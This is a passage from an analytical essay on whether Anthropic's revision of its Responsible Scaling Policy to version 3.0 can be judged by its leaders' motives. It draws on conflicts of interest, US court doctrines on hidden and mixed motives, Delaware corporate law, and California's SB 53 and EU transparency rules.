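Anthropic's explanations of version 3.0 differ. The policy itself contains a collective-action argument. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Karnofsky, who led the drafting, put design flaws first.

Karnofsky also wrote that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He agrees with the policy that pausing alone could do harm. But a reader of the policy might expect Anthropic to work hard for an agreement between developers, whereas Karnofsky doesn't see improving such coordination as a key goal of scaling policies.

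This doesn't show that either explanation is a pretext. Karnofsky says people tell different stories about what changed because they understood the purpose of the original policy differently. He describes the announcement as the leadership's account and his essay as his own.

One person can also have several motives. Jared Kaplan said that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would probably "lose relevance as an innovator" (quoted by thezvi). A company that loses relevance loses both its influence on safety and its customers, and Kaplan may care about both. Karnofsky wants to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but thinks that very costly safety measures provoke a backlash. An observer would struggle to distinguish him from someone who only wanted to protect revenue. It would help to see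 how he responded to a costly safety measure that was unlikely to provoke a backlash.

Motives can also change between drafting and approval. Staff were discussing something like version 3.0 by January 2025, but the board approved it only shortly before its release. The directors therefore voted with about a year's more information about competitors, customers and politics than Karnofsky had when he started, and their reasons could have included events from 2026 that he couldn't have known about in early 2025.

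In *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, Nourse advises judges to give later decisions about a text priority over earlier ones. A similar approach seems sensible here. The drafters' motives are the best guide to why version 3.0 says what it does, and the directors' motives to why it became policy. Karnofsky had worked as an adviser to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who formally proposes changes together with the chief executive. His long, candid essay is good evidence of one influential employee's motives, but much weaker evidence of the board's. A leaked message from one greedy executive would have the same limitation.

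### The money at stake

Oliver Habryka wrote that the senior employees who had vouched for the old policy were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars each, and often billions. Another critic was astonished that people wrote long replies to Karnofsky without mentioning his financial interest. The critic expected Dario Amodei to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and Karnofsky to become one through his wife, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei.

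Having a financial interest in a decision doesn't prove that the interest motivated it. Senior staff at most AI companies own shares, so knowing that they do hardly helps to distinguish a steadfast company from an opportunistic one. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if staff at both kinds of company always own shares, learning that they do leaves credibility at 0.48. Anthropic's leaders also had a financial interest when they adopted the pause commitment in 2023 and when they refused the Pentagon's demands, so that interest alone can't explain why they changed course.

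A critic can answer that the interest stayed the same while the commitment became more burdensome. In 2023, a pause was a distant prospect. By early 2026, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. This makes the charge more plausible, but it is also consistent with the leaders caring only about safety and having begun to look seriously at what a pause would achieve.

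The charge is stronger if it is about judgement rather than motive. People find an argument more convincing when they stand to gain from it, often without noticing, so an employee could sincerely support the revision and still be a poor judge of it. Anthropic applies this principle to outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their superiors must not have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. These rules apply without proof that a particular reviewer is biased.

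By that standard, no employee with shares could be an independent reviewer of version 3.0. Such employees' arguments may still be right, but their endorsement of the revision should count for little. Agreement from people without shares counts for more. Williams and Freund largely accepted the collective-action argument, and Habryka, a severe critic of the company, called the old policy unworkable.

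Anthropic's procedure requires the board to consult the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial interest in the company. But the trustees can't veto a change, and thezvi did not see why he should "put that much stock" in the trust, given its composition and Anthropic's past actions.

Outside assessors can have conflicts of interest too. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community's social circles and could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company. An assessor who hopes for those donations has an interest in judging Anthropic leniently, but that interest doesn't prove the assessor's motive any more than owning shares proves an employee's.

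### Bad faith when everyone is sincere

Habryka doubted that the employees who had described the old policy as binding would ever say that someone had deceived them, since they had drafted the policy themselves. thezvi considered the possibility that they really had a false impression.

A company could mislead applicants without anyone lying. Suppose Cedar's recruiters have read its policy and believe what they tell applicants, that the company will pause if its safeguards aren't ready. The directors believe they can amend the policy whenever they like, and assume everyone understands this. They don't know what the recruiters are saying. Applicants then join Cedar under a false impression, and Cedar benefits.

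An individualist would find no bad faith here, because nobody knowingly let the applicants rely on something false. At worst, a manager was careless about checking what recruiters said. On the corporate-agent view, Cedar arguably did know. Its directors knew the policy wasn't firm, its recruiters knew applicants thought it was, and a well-run company would have put the two facts together. But Cedar's failure to do so looks more like negligence than deceit.

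Cedar looks worse if it corrects only the mistakes that hurt it. Suppose its managers quickly stop recruiters from making the company sound less careful than it is, but never notice when recruiters make it sound more careful. Each manager could be sincere, but the false impressions that remain would be the ones that help Cedar. A process like this could explain the vaguer wording that Zhu found in developers' announcements of weakened commitments.

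On the pattern view, it would be fair to call this bad faith on the organisation's part, since outsiders need to protect themselves from it much as they would from a liar. But this stretches the ordinary meaning of "bad faith", so a critic who uses the term should make clear that they aren't accusing any particular person of dishonesty.

Cedar's directors can also lose this kind of sincerity. If somebody tells them what the recruiters have been saying and they do nothing, they are knowingly letting people rely on a false impression. So it matters who at Anthropic heard complaints, and when. Habryka says that during the original exchange with Evan Hubinger, people raised the possibility that Anthropic would simply change its policy. That is evidence of what Hubinger had heard, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's directors knew.

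### What a forecast needs

The credibility view is mainly about forecasting, and a forecaster can use the pattern view to decide what to look for. For example, Karnofsky expects Anthropic's new safety goals to work partly because teams that miss them will embarrass the company and "performance reviews will reflect this". If Anthropic published enough about its goals and its management, an assessor could check whether missing a goal had either consequence, without having to work out what anyone at the company wanted.

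A pattern in a company's behavior can become an explanation that fits anything the company does. If Anthropic weakens a commitment, a critic can say that the company responds to competition and cite the weakening as proof. To avoid this, the critic would need to predict which commitments Anthropic will keep and which it will drop.

When a company's record is short, a forecaster also needs evidence of its directors' motives. Cedar has dropped one commitment, when nobody could measure the threshold, rivals were ahead and revenue was at stake. A board of three directors who all thought like Ito would have done the same, so its record would be identical. But if the threshold became measurable while rivals were still ahead and revenue was still at stake, that board would keep its next commitment and Cedar would drop its own.

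One appointment could also make the record misleading. If somebody who thinks like Ito replaces Okafor, Cedar's vote will depend only on the measurement problem and no longer on revenue. The pattern view can accommodate this by treating the directors' motives as evidence of how the company will behave. Assessors who hold the credibility view can therefore get most of what they need for a forecast from the pattern view, provided they keep looking at individual directors. That view can't support an accusation of lying, because such an accusation requires a particular person who lied.

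An individual's motive is better evidence of a company's motive when fewer people share the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so good evidence about those two people's motives may be nearly as useful for judging such decisions as evidence about the whole company.

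## How courts treat hidden and mixed motives

Judges have had to deal with the motives of bodies much larger than a company's board, including legislatures with hundreds of members. American courts have developed several rules for this, each to settle a practical question, such as whether to void a law or give a teacher his job back. An assessor who wants to borrow one of these rules should first check that it suits their own purpose.

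### Two refusals to look at motive

In 1962, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, ran five swimming pools, four for white residents and one for Black residents. After a federal court declared the city's segregation unconstitutional, Jackson desegregated its parks, golf courses and zoo. But it closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth. The YMCA kept running that pool, apparently for whites only. The council said it could not operate integrated pools safely or economically. Black residents sued, arguing that the city had closed the pools to avoid integration.

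The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the city in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Justice Hugo Black accepted that some evidence supported the residents' account of the motive. But substantial evidence also supported the council's explanation, and he thought a court could hardly ever find the "sole" or "dominant" motive of a group of legislators. He added that even if motive could be proved, a council whose measure was struck down only because its supporters had bad motives could pass it again for better reasons, and it would presumably then be valid.

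Black drew on *United States v. O'Brien*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1968. David O'Brien had burned his draft card, which Congress had made a crime three years earlier. He argued that Congress wanted to suppress protest, relying mainly on statements by three of its members. The Court replied that one legislator's speech doesn't show why scores of others voted for a law. The House had passed this one by 393 votes to 1. The Court added that Congress could pass an identical law after somebody made a "wiser" speech.

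Even in *O'Brien*, the judges recognised exceptions. Courts consult legislators' statements when they need to work out what a law means. They may also examine motive when someone claims that a law is a bill of attainder, which punishes particular people without a trial. Courts can't always tell whether a law is a punishment without asking what it was for. Identifying a pretext also requires asking about motive.

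An assessor who followed *Palmer* would give the same rating to the frameworks of Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical developers, because Birch could adopt the same text again tomorrow after properly discussing the measurement problem. That is a good reason to ignore motive when rating the text, but a weak reason to ignore it when predicting what Birch will do. If the same directors voted again, still hoping to ship before the share sale, only the minutes would change. If new directors reconsidered the evidence and adopted the same framework, an assessor would have reason to trust Birch more.

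Chief Justice Warren Burger worried that cities would offer fewer services if starting a service "locked in" the city. This resembles the concern that companies will promise less if assessors punish them for suspected motives. But a rule against one forbidden motive would still leave a city free to close a pool for other reasons. In dissent, Justice William Douglas quoted an earlier opinion by Justice William Brennan, who said a city could close a park "for no reason at all", but not solely to avoid its duty to desegregate it. Similarly, Birch may be free to change its policy without giving a reason, and still do wrong if the change is part of a deception.

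Douglas also quoted judges who thought the closure had taught Black residents that they could lose a public facility by protesting. The city formally treated everyone alike, but the closure did extra harm to people who understood why it had happened.

The analogy with *Palmer* holds only in part. Judges are reluctant to examine legislators' motives partly because they don't want to intrude on another branch of government. Assessors owe AI companies no such deference, and a critical report is a much milder step than striking down a law. But assessors have the same difficulty finding out why a group acted.

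### A list of evidence

Eisenberg (1986), in *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)*, notes that two later decisions undermined the refusal to consider motive. One was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977). A non-profit developer wanted to build 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where only 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black. The village board voted six to one against rezoning the land, which was reserved for single-family houses. The developer argued that the refusal was racially discriminatory.

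The Court held that a plaintiff must prove a discriminatory purpose, but only as "a motivating factor". It need not be the main one. Public bodies nearly always weigh several considerations, and judges normally leave the weighing to them. Racial discrimination, however, "is not just another competing consideration", so proof that it played a part ends the usual deference. The Court then listed kinds of evidence that could help to prove it. An assessor could apply the same list to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy:

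| Kind of evidence | Arlington Heights | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the decision | Minorities were 18% of the area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the homes | It removed duties that could have forced a costly pause |
| History | The village had reserved the area for single-family houses since 1959 | Anthropic had weakened commitments before, once about a week before a release |
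| Events leading up to it | Little that looked suspicious | The Pentagon's ultimatum came the same week, but work on the revision had begun a year earlier |
| Departures from usual procedure | Nobody asked the village planner for an opinion | Anthropic published no marked-up text, as it did for most other revisions |
| Departures from usual standards | The village had applied its policy on apartments fairly consistently | Anthropic amended the policy without claiming that the conditions of its escape clause had arisen |
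| Records and statements | The minutes were almost entirely about zoning | Anthropic and its staff explained the change at length, but the board's minutes are private |

The village won. The plaintiffs had emphasized that the planner's opinion was missing, but they never showed what part the planner usually played in such decisions, so the omission proved little. The missing marked-up text also proves little, because Anthropic rewrote the policy so thoroughly that a marked-up version might have been almost unreadable. On the public evidence, a critic who accused Anthropic of pretext would probably lose too.

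The plaintiffs in Arlington Heights had the official minutes and could question board members about the information they had when they voted. No assessor can make Anthropic's directors answer questions. If an assessor fails to prove a pretext from press reports and blog posts, that failure therefore does less to clear Anthropic than the court's judgment did to clear the village.

The test also only works if everyone knows which motive is forbidden. The Constitution forbids racial discrimination by public bodies, but nothing forbids a company to consider revenue, and every AI company surely does. If revenue were a forbidden motive, nearly every revision would fail. An assessor using the test should instead look for evidence of bad faith, for instance that the directors meant to mislead people about what would happen under the new policy.

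### Whether the decision would have been the same

Even if the plaintiffs had proved a racial motive, Arlington Heights could still have won by showing that it would have made the same decision without that motive. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to a single employee's claim in *Mt. Healthy City Board of Education v. Doyle*, decided the same day.

Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, called a radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress, and the station reported it as news. About a month later, the school board accepted the superintendent's recommendation not to rehire him. Doyle had also sworn about students, argued with cafeteria staff over a serving of spaghetti, and made an obscene gesture to two girls. When he asked for the board's reasons, he received a letter that mentioned the radio call and the gesture. A trial judge gave him his job back with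 lost pay because the Constitution protected the call and the call had played a "substantial part" in the board's decision.

The Supreme Court thought this went too far and sent the case back. Under its test, the employee must first prove that protected conduct was a motivating factor in the decision. The employer must then prove that it would probably have made the same decision anyway. Without the second step, a teacher who was about to lose his job for good reasons could keep it by calling a radio station. The Court wanted Doyle to be neither better nor worse off for having made the call.

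Doyle had no tenure, so the board could have let him go for no reason at all, but it still had to show that it would have let him go anyway.

If an assessor obtained a memo showing that the share sale motivated Birch's leaders to drop the pause commitment, Birch could not pass the second step just by pointing out that nobody could measure the threshold. It would need evidence such as an earlier recommendation from its scientists that its leaders were already preparing to follow, or a record of dropping another unmeasurable threshold when no launch depended on it. Under T. M. Scanlon's more lenient approach to permissibility, a good reason counts in Birch's favour even if nobody there would have acted on it.

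Moving the burden of proof in this way would suit assessors, because the company holds nearly all the records. Outsiders would first have to produce real evidence of a hidden motive, and a hostile headline would not be enough. Once they have produced that evidence, they can fairly expect the company to answer with documents, and draw their own conclusions if it doesn't.

If a company passes the test, its decision is cleared, but an assessor learns little about its next one. Cedar, whose three directors each had a different reason, would pass, even though its commitments are much more likely to fail when revenue is at stake. The judges in Doyle's case were asking whether he had lost his job because of the call, but a forecaster wants to know what the company will do in other circumstances.

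Courts also have to reach a verdict, so in most civil cases a claim that is 40% likely to be true fails. A forecaster can still give such a claim some weight. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a company that had weakened one commitment had a credibility of 0.48 on its others, which fell to 0.35 with evidence of a pretext. If an assessor thinks a leaked memo showing a pretext is 40% likely to be genuine, and would learn nothing from a forgery, credibility should fall to 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.43. An assessor should be much more than 40% sure before publishing an accusation of lying, because a false accusation can do serious harm.

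### A permissible policy with a contrived reason

In March 2018, Wilbur Ross, the US commerce secretary, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau recommended using existing government records instead. It predicted the question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%.

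In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court found nothing wrong with the citizenship question itself, which Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add to the 2020 census. The Census Bureau could collect citizenship data from government records alone or from records and the question together, and both methods had flaws. With records alone, it would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if it also asked the question. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the choice was for Ross to make, and that his decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained."

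The Court still sent the decision back, by a 5–4 vote according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*. According to the opinion, quoted in the law firm Steptoe's *Supreme Court agrees with Judge Furman that census citizenship question was added*, the Commerce Department had gone "to great lengths" to get the Justice Department, or any other willing agency, to ask for the data. Roberts concluded that Ross's only stated reason, the Voting Rights Act, "seems to have been contrived," as quoted by Courthouse News.

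The rule exists so that outsiders can check what officials do. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) quotes Roberts as writing that agencies must offer "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can scrutinise. If judges accepted contrived reasons, they would be reviewing arguments that played no part in the decision.

The Court said judges may not reject a stated reason merely because an official also had unstated ones, or took office already wanting the policy. Ross lost because the reason he gave explained so little of what his department had done.

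The Court did not ban the question either. Ross could have tried again with an honest explanation, so by Justice Black's reasoning in *Palmer* the ruling should have been futile. But the government gave up on the question within weeks. It was short of time to print the census forms, which may have mattered as much as the ruling, but having to give a genuine reason was clearly more than a formality.

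The census case is the closest of these cases to Birch's, because Ross was free to choose the policy but gave a reason that wasn't his own. To make the same finding about Birch, an assessor would have to show that the measurement problem had little or nothing to do with the decision. A memo showing that the share sale also mattered would not be enough. An assessor who met that standard could follow the Court by leaving the rating of the text alone, rejecting the explanation and asking for another. The public evidence about version 3.0 falls well short of that standard, since the differences between Anthropic's explanations don't make any of them contrived.

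Unlike a federal agency, however, a company has no general duty to explain a voluntary policy. An agency uses power that Congress has given it, and it must disclose its reasons so that courts can check how it used that power. If it gives none, it will usually lose in court. xAI published no explanation for its four revisions, so there was no stated reason that anyone could find contrived. An assessor who penalized only contrived reasons would reward that silence, so assessors should mark down missing explanations as well.

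### What company law means by bad faith

Courts are far more forgiving towards company directors. Delaware law governs the boards of many American companies, including Anthropic's. Under its business judgment rule, judges presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith, and honestly believed their decision was best for the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court won't second-guess the decision. Courts defer because judges have little expertise in business, and because directors who had to pay for every honest mistake would avoid useful risks.

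Shareholders of the Walt Disney Company tested the limits of this rule by suing its directors over Michael Ovitz, whom the company hired as president in 1995. He did badly, and Disney dismissed him after 14 months with a severance package worth about $130 million. The shareholders claimed that the directors had approved his contract and his departure without proper care or in bad faith. The directors won at trial, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in 2006, although the board's process had fallen well short of best practice.

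The Delaware court distinguished bad faith from carelessness. Directors act in bad faith if they intend to harm the company, consciously disregard a duty they know they have, knowingly break the law, or deliberately pursue some purpose other than the company's interests. Even gross negligence is not bad faith on its own.

A shareholder would find it very hard to use this definition against Birch's directors for dropping the pause commitment. The directors wanted the share sale to go well, and a successful sale is normally good for the company. Critics of AI companies object most to this motive, but company law usually treats it as proper. Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, so they can show good faith towards the company while acting in what critics would call bad faith towards the public.

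Anthropic's position is slightly different because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. A director who cared only about revenue would be neglecting part of the job. But Delaware law gives directors wide latitude in how they do this, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so a researcher who joined because of the pause commitment but holds no shares can't bring such a suit.

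An assessor can still use the distinction between carelessness and conscious disregard. Cedar's recruiters overstated how firm its policy was, but its directors would come close to what the Delaware court called bad faith only if they ignored a warning about the overstatement. To show this, an assessor would need evidence that the warning reached them, such as an email or a board paper.

### What the law now requires of AI developers

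California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and made some AI safety policies mandatory. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

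The Act doesn't define a material modification, as Zhu points out, and it doesn't require a list of changes. It also asks for *a* justification, which doesn't have to be the actual reason for the decision. Birch could meet this duty by publishing a sound argument, even if its leaders had never cared about it.

However, the Act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks either. An exception covers only statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone is no defence. Alder could rely on the exception if it had sensible grounds for saying that nobody could measure the threshold.

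Birch's case would be harder to decide. It could truthfully say that nobody could measure the threshold, but it would be lying if it gave that as its reason for changing the policy. California's attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties under the Act, would have to argue that the false reason was a misleading statement about how Birch manages risk, and that it was material. The argument seems reasonable, because people use a company's reasons to predict what it will do next. But a court might think the Act is about tests and safeguards, and that Birch had described those accurately. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of this size.

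A misleading description of a change would be easier to prove than a misleading account of the motive behind it. Zhu gives an example from Google DeepMind, whose framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old wording gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The new wording drops the example and the dates and refers only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. If a developer covered by the Act did the same now, the attorney general could compare the two texts and the announcement without having to prove motive. The developer might still reply that it had sharpened other levels, or that it honestly thought the new wording was clearer.

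SB 53 also makes a legal distinction between breaking a policy and changing it. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its published framework, but it may weaken that framework if it publishes the new text and a justification in time.

Anthropic meets its legal duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework, not through the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Zhu found that version 3.0 of the policy moved some commitments on security audits into the compliance framework, and that Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention the connection. Someone who read only the voluntary policy would think those commitments had been dropped, although they may now be more enforceable. The ban on misleading statements is not limited to the compliance framework, so it can also cover Anthropic's public statements about the voluntary policy.

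Anthropic's compliance framework promises an itemised changelog as well as justifications, which is more than the Act requires. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the first three texts from the site that hosted them, so readers could not check the changes the company described.

In the European Union, signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories agree to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to attach a changelog to each update, explaining how and why they changed the framework. They must send the update within five business days to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. A company could meet the requirement to explain how the framework changed with a vague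 summary, and Zhu found that such summaries often omit individual changes, but the AI Office receives each version and can compare them itself. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These laws are too new to know how strictly officials will read words such as "material" and "misleading", and there is no sign yet that they have made revisions easier to follow. Developers did not clearly announce 60% of the material changes in the three revisions Zhu examined from before 2026, and 67% in the five from after SB 53 took effect. Zhu doesn't claim that the law caused the increase or failed to prevent it, because eight revisions are too few to tell and the companies differ. Some of the documents may also fall outside SB 53, as Anthropic's voluntary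 policy probably does.
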